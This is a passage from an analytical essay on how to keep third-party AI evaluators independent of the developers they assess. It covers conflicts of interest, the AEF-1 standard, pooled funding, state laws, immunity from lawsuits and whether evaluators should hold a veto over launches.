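Here *q* is the chance that an honest report would cause the evaluator to lose the client, *B* is the value of that client's future business, *p* is the chance that somebody catches the evaluator softening a report, and *L* is what the evaluator would then lose. Suppose a client is worth $2 million in future business and there is a 50% chance that it will leave after a bad report. An honest report then costs the evaluator $1 million on average. If a softened report has a 5% chance of being caught, at a cost of $5 million, it costs only $250,000 on average.

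Random assignment brings *q* close to zero because the client no longer chooses the evaluator. Repeat measurements raise *p*. If *p* were 25%, the expected cost of softening would be $1.25 million, enough to make honesty more profitable even if clients still chose their evaluators. Random assignment still needs some checks, because without them an evaluator would have little reason to work hard, even with no reason to lie.

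AI evaluations differ from pollution audits in two ways. First, Gujarat's regulator could punish or even close a factory based on an honest report, so better information led to cleaner factories, whereas an honest report on an AI model may lead to nothing. Second, a chimney's emissions are easy to measure again, but some AI evaluations are harder to repeat. A second evaluator could easily rerun 50 trials of the clinics' email agent. METR's judgment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research would be harder to reproduce because it rested partly on ambiguous evidence.

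### Access

An evaluator with its own funding still needs access to developers' models. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, is publicly funded but relies on developers' cooperation to test models before release.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish control over a test's design from control over the computers, data, funding and models needed to run it. In the 12 African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who had only the first kind of control never achieved more than partial independence. This result follows partly from their definitions, since they ask whether an evaluator can run hostile tests without risking its access, but the distinction is still useful. They count a charitable grant as the evaluator's own resource while it lasts, but free credits from a company as only partly the evaluator's own, because the company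 can withdraw them. By that measure, METR controls the funding for its salaries but not the resources it needs to run its tests.

A legal right of access could solve this problem, but more money can't. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator write a plan before testing, stating what it needs and why. A public or nonprofit oversight body would then check that the requests are proportionate. A company that objected would have to suggest an alternative, and if the two sides still disagreed, a neutral arbitrator would make a binding decision. The European Union's Digital Services Act has a similar procedure for researchers who want data from online platforms.

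Kalkar and colleagues would also let evaluators conclude that they don't have enough evidence to judge, so that a company could not pass an evaluation by withholding information. This only works if that conclusion has consequences, because a developer that could still launch after a finding of "insufficient evidence" would often prefer it to a bad result.

### Shares, jobs and friendships

Shares in a developer are the easiest tie to deal with, since an evaluator can keep anyone who owns them from working on that developer's evaluation. Apollo's policy excludes anyone with a financial interest in the company under evaluation.

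The evaluating organization may also have an owner with an interest in the result. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. According to Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic still holds the shares or has any control over Goodfire. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the rules American heart doctors use when they write treatment guidelines. Under those rules, a panel member with ties to a company that makes a competing product may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

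Evaluators' job ties to developers are harder to avoid, because many people who know how to evaluate advanced models learned it at a developer. Curi reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR, and that AI companies and safety officials think such people are well suited to the work. Former employees know where to look and which excuses are weak, but they may also own shares in the developer, want to go back or find it hard to criticize former colleagues. Bak-Coleman, citing METR's own disclosures, found that one person who worked on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR did tell readers, but it should have taken that person off the assessment.

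Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between AI companies and auditors. US rules already bar an accounting firm from auditing a company for a year after a member of its audit team becomes that company's chief executive or chief financial officer. The bodies that oversee auditors need such rules too, as a case involving the accounting firm KPMG shows. KPMG hired staff from the US audit oversight board who gave it confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle that case and another over cheating on training exams.

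A long ban on evaluating a former employer would exclude many of the few people who can do this work. An evaluation organization could reasonably keep staff off evaluations of a former employer for a year and disclose their history for longer. The scientific journal PNAS, for example, asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous four years. An evaluator negotiating a job with a developer can evaluate other companies' systems until the talks end.

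Critics object most to evaluators' friendships and marriages with people connected to developers. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That answers the charge that he was on the board during the investigation, but it doesn't establish whether the couple already knew he might join.

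METR's conflict-of-interest policy includes a good test. Staff write down the full details of a possible conflict and ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less if METR published those details. The weakness is that people at METR answer the question. Gyges suggests hiring an accounting firm to review METR's conflicts publicly, which would be cheap compared with most evaluations.

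*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) applies METR's test to the whole field. Bak-Coleman says that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluator was called "Cleaner Futures". Most people would be suspicious, and they would be right to ask for more evidence, but the structure doesn't show that a particular finding is wrong. In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about its warning threshold, shortly before Anthropic was due to go public.

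Curi reported that critics have attacked evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a charitable movement in which many people think AI could cause a catastrophe. An evaluator with those ties might be both too lenient toward friends at Anthropic and too quick to see catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that evaluators and developers who share social networks and ideas about AI risk could form a "monoculture" that would weaken the evaluators' scrutiny.

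If evaluators all have similar backgrounds, disclosing their backgrounds won't solve the problem, because their disclosures would look alike. Giving some of the work to evaluators from other fields, such as hospital safety or bank fraud, would help. Evaluation organizations could also rotate staff. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations its own inspectors at power plants, normally moves them after seven years at most so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. Embedded evaluators share offices with developers' staff, so two years would be a more sensible limit for them.

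### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organizations, has written a standard called AEF-1 that covers several of these ties. It sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation, with a checklist that evaluators can publish beside their results. In Adan and colleagues' summary of its main demands, the evaluator needs at least open-ended access to question the model, and ideally access to its internal workings. It also needs enough time, and enough computing power to explore unexpected results. It must control the scope, the methods and how it presents its findings.

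AEF-1 also says the developer must not control the evaluator's organization or finances, and that the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. People must stay out of an evaluation if they or their immediate family directly own shares in the developer.

Bak-Coleman found several gaps in the AEF-1 standard. Its checklist covers only staff who work for the developer or its direct competitors during the evaluation, so it omits someone who left last month or has a job offer. Tom Cunningham, for example, left OpenAI for METR and is credited in METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his earlier job. The standard also lets a competitor control the evaluator, as long as the evaluator discloses the competitor's shares, and it doesn't require any information about donors' stakes in AI companies.

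These criticisms are fair, and adding three questions to AEF-1 would address most of them: who at the evaluator has worked for the company in the past four years, who is discussing a job with it, and which of the evaluator's large donors have invested in it. AEF-1 is still worth using because an evaluator that meets its conditions on access and control avoids some of the worst problems in METR's 2023 agreements. Its bigger limitation is that evaluators fill in their own checklists.

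### Assurance levels and an overseer of auditors

The four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose would tell readers how much an auditor had taken on trust.

| Level | What the auditor can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speak mainly about a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice, and a baseline for all advanced AI |
| 2 | See more private information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
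| 3 | Take still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

For the email agent, a level 1 auditor might test the version that the developer supplied. A level 2 auditor might also read the developer's incident records and interview the engineers who built the filter. Only a level 4 auditor could be confident that the developer had not supplied a safer version than the one on sale. If a clinic understood the levels and was told that an audit was level 1, it would know to ask whether the tested version was the same as the one on sale.

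An audit's level describes how deeply the auditor looked, not what the auditor found, so a model could pass a level 1 audit and fail a level 2 audit. Developers could exploit this by advertising the level and leaving out the result.

Somebody also has to check that an audit deserves its level. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need the government's approval. They also want standard contracts, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. Many of the paper's 48 authors work at organizations that do such audits or might do them, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the work well, but they also stand to gain if governments require more of it.

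The model for this overseer is the US audit oversight board, the PCAOB. Congress created it in 2002 after Enron and other scandals. Listed companies and, since 2010, brokers must pay it an annual fee, and the SEC approves its budget, which was about $360 million for 2026. Its inspectors re-examine a selection of audits each year. In 2023, they found that in 46% of the audits they examined, the accounting firm had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. It is still high for a profession more than a century old.

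The fee keeps the board from depending on any one company for money, but it does not protect the board from politicians. The SEC removed the board's chair in 2021, and another chair left at the SEC's request in 2025, both times after a change of administration. Also in 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC, but the Senate's rules did not allow the plan in that kind of bill. The board survived with a smaller budget, and Kalkar and colleagues were still recommending it as a model in November 2026. An overseer of AI auditors would face the same danger, probably sooner, because the AI industry is richer and the overseer would have fewer political allies.

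### A pooled fund

The PCAOB's fee pays only for the overseer, and listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund that would also pay independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are evaluators that a public body has licensed or designated.

A law would require AI companies to pay into the fund in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects the amount of work their products create. A fund administrator, which neither companies nor evaluators would help govern, would then run each evaluation in stages:

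1. Qualified IVOs bid for the work by submitting test plans.
2. A committee rejects bids that are technically weak or insecure, and compares the cost of the rest.
3. If several IVOs qualify, it chooses by rotation or open competition. The company can object to a choice only because of a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications.
4. The IVO gets paid as it completes agreed stages of the work. Its pay does not depend on a favorable result, and it earns no more for finding more faults.
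5. A protected reserve pays for retests and for other IVOs to repeat disputed work. Neither the company nor the first IVO can block this.

The plan has most of the elements of the Gujarat reform, but a committee chooses the evaluators instead of assigning them at random. That is sensible when evaluators' skills differ so much, but it gives people a reason to lobby the committee. The committee could get some of the benefits of both methods by drawing lots among the qualified bidders.

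Kalkar and colleagues divide the work according to four principles:

- An IVO's findings are "evidence, not verdicts". Regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide what to do about them.
- Those who set the rules do not apply them.
- Those who apply the rules do not police themselves.
- Those who pay for evaluations do not control them.

Speed is the main practical difficulty. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers release a new model about every two months. A bidding round could easily take that long. The fund could instead assign an IVO to each developer for a fixed term, perhaps two years, so that a team is already in place when a new model arrives. A longer assignment would make the team more familiar with the developer's staff, which could help its work but weaken its independence.

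Most of the institutions in the plan do not exist yet, so an evaluator that wants to be more independent next month can't wait for them. But several could start as small voluntary versions. For example, six developers could each pay into a trust that picks their evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues point to the trust through which Meta funds its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. The trust keeps Meta from paying board members directly, but the board would eventually run out of money if Meta stopped contributing.

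### What American laws require

State legislators have begun to build parts of such a system. Kalkar and colleagues summarize the main laws and proposals.

| Law or proposal | Status | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Requires yearly outside audits of large developers of advanced AI, covering catastrophic risks, from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | Lets a state agency designate IVOs that show expertise, independence and documented methods |
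| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law since May 2026 | Starts a pilot in which up to five state-approved IVOs assess AI systems whose makers volunteer |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Would have federally licensed IVOs audit advanced models twice a year |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in Congress since July 2026 | Would require the largest developers to undergo an assessment by licensed IVOs every six months |

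Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires developers to undergo an audit. Its auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but the law doesn't name an agency to decide who qualifies. That leaves open who will decide whether an evaluator that accepts millions of dollars' worth of free model usage is financially independent. In California, an agency will check evaluators' qualifications, and would-be IVOs need the designation by 2028, but no developer has to hire one. A separate California law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. A developer covered by the Illinois law could choose an IVO that California has approved, which would combine Illinois's mandatory audit with California's check on qualifications.

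None of these measures, as Kalkar and colleagues describe them, gives an evaluator a veto. Most also concentrate on catastrophes. A draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress would have the government act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. An email agent that leaks patients' records would fall far below that threshold.

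In Connecticut, a company whose system passes an evaluation can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues it. This gives companies a reason to volunteer for evaluation, but it also makes a lenient evaluation more valuable to them. A patient suing over leaked records might have to overcome a certificate from an evaluator that never tested for leaks. Courts should give such a certificate weight only for the risks and the version of the system it covered.

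### Immunity from lawsuits

The Great American AI Act would protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of willful misconduct. There is a good argument for some protection. A small nonprofit that misses one fault in a product with a hundred million users could face claims far larger than its assets, a danger that worried Judge Cardozo in *Ultramares*. Developers could also use lawsuits to intimidate evaluators that publish unfavorable results. Without protection, the most careful evaluators might leave the field first because they have the most to lose.

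But immunity on those terms would cover an evaluator that was careless, and probably one that was reckless. Financial auditors, by contrast, can be sued by their clients for negligence. If an IVO skips the tests it promised and calls the email agent safe, the clinics that relied on that finding should have some remedy.

Brundage and colleagues propose a "safe harbor" that protects good-faith auditors only if they follow established best practices. Auditors would still have a reason to be careful, but the profession would first have to agree on those practices. Until it does, lawmakers could cap damages for ordinary negligence, as Germany did for financial auditors, and leave evaluators fully liable for reckless or deliberate falsehoods. They could also give evaluators more protection when a developer sues over an accurate but unfavorable report than when someone sues after relying on a falsely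 favorable one.

### Should evaluators have a veto?

Supporters of a veto can argue that a developer now loses little by ignoring an evaluator's advice. An evaluator with a veto would not have to persuade directors who have already promised investors a launch date. The developer would also have a strong reason to share evidence, since an unconvinced evaluator could block the launch. The evaluator could act within days, while a government agency might take months to understand the problem.

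Kalkar and colleagues disagree because they think IVOs should supply evidence for others to judge. How much risk to patients' privacy to accept in return for shorter waits at a clinic is not a technical question. Voters can't remove METR for answering it badly, as they could a government. This is the best argument against a private veto, and better tests would not weaken it.

The tests are also immature. Cotra worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" too early, because companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous and a test catches 60 of them. If the test also wrongly flags 10% of the 900 safe models, an evaluator that vetoed every flagged model would block 150, 90 of them by mistake. The vetoes might still be worthwhile if a dangerous launch did much more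 harm than a mistaken delay, but developers would soon have plenty of mistaken vetoes to complain about.

A veto can also make an evaluator less independent. If a developer needs the evaluator's approval to sell a product worth billions, it has far more reason to pressure the evaluator, hire its staff or switch to a more lenient competitor. In Europe, makers of high-risk medical devices can't sell them without a certificate from a private inspection company, which they choose and pay. One of these companies, TÜV Rheinland, certified the French firm PIP for years while PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV's power to keep the implants off the market did not make it inspect PIP more closely. Around 300,000 women or more received the implants. TÜV said that PIP had deceived it, and PIP had hidden the silicone from inspectors. A Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent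 in 2021, though Germany's Federal Court of Justice had rejected a patient's claim against it in 2017.

A public regulator is therefore better suited to hold a permanent veto. But the principle of "evidence, not verdicts" works only if somebody else is ready to give the verdict, and no American regulator currently has a general power to stop the launch of a dangerous AI model. Until one does, if nobody has to act on an evaluator's evidence, the developer still decides whether to launch.

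Lawmakers could give evaluators a temporary veto instead. A licensed evaluator that found a serious danger could delay a launch for, say, 14 days, during which a regulator would have to allow the launch, forbid it or order more tests. In the example above, each of the 90 mistakes would then delay a product by two weeks rather than block it. The FDA uses a similar delay for the first human trials of a new drug. A company must wait 30 days after applying, and the agency can stop the trial before it begins.

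The law should limit an evaluator's temporary veto to listed kinds of finding and require the evaluator to publish at least a summary of its reasons. The veto should also cover new uses inside the company, because otherwise a developer could use a dangerous model for its own research while the public launch was on hold. If the regulator did not respond by its deadline, the launch should stay on hold for the most serious dangers and go ahead for the rest. Nobody has tried this with AI, and a regulator without expert staff might wait until just before the deadline and approve whatever it had been sent.

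### How each design would change who is to blame

The evaluator has different choices under each of these designs, so people can fairly blame it for different things. The developer remains responsible for the launch under all of them.

| Design | What the evaluator answers for | Who else may share the blame |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses and pays | Its findings, and having accepted terms that reward leniency | Usually nobody outside the developer |
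| A pooled fund chooses and pays | Its findings, with less excuse for softening them | The fund, if it assigned an unqualified evaluator |
| The evaluator has a permanent veto | Its findings, launches it wrongly allowed and products it wrongly blocked | An overseer that ignored signs of careless work |
| A regulator decides | Giving the regulator accurate and complete findings in time | Officials who ignored the findings |
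| The evaluator has a temporary veto | Its findings, and whether it used the delay when it should have | Officials, once the matter has reached them |

Evaluators would probably soften fewer reports if a pooled fund paid them, and those that still did would deserve more blame. The evaluator that changed "12 of 50 trials" to "occasional errors" is a little less to blame if the developer was its main client and it feared losing the contract. It would not have that excuse if a pooled fund had assigned it to the evaluation and would pay it the same for either wording.

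An evaluator with a permanent veto could no longer defend itself by saying that it couldn't have stopped the launch. If it knew about the 12 leaks and let the agent go on sale, it would share responsibility for the thefts, even if its report was honest. It would also owe something to the clinics and patients if it carelessly blocked a safe product that they needed. Some evaluators may prefer to advise because they don't want this responsibility, but that isn't a good reason for lawmakers to leave the power with developers.

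If a regulator controls launches, an evaluator that delivers the true figure in time has done its main job. If officials allow the launch anyway, they and the developer are to blame for that decision. Their approval would not excuse a developer that had hidden evidence from them or that learned of a new danger afterward. Legal immunity would stop people from suing a careless evaluator, but the evaluator would still be to blame for its carelessness.

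Independence also adds people to the process. Kalkar and colleagues list 15 kinds of participant, from standards bodies and arbitrators to insurers and the public. Separating these roles prevents conflicts of interest but worsens the problem of many hands. After a theft of patient records, the IVO could say that it followed the approved plan, the oversight body could say that the plan met the standard, and the standards body could say that nobody had told it about email. A law that creates such a system should therefore require one named official to approve or refuse each disputed launch and to give written reasons that respond to the evaluator's findings.
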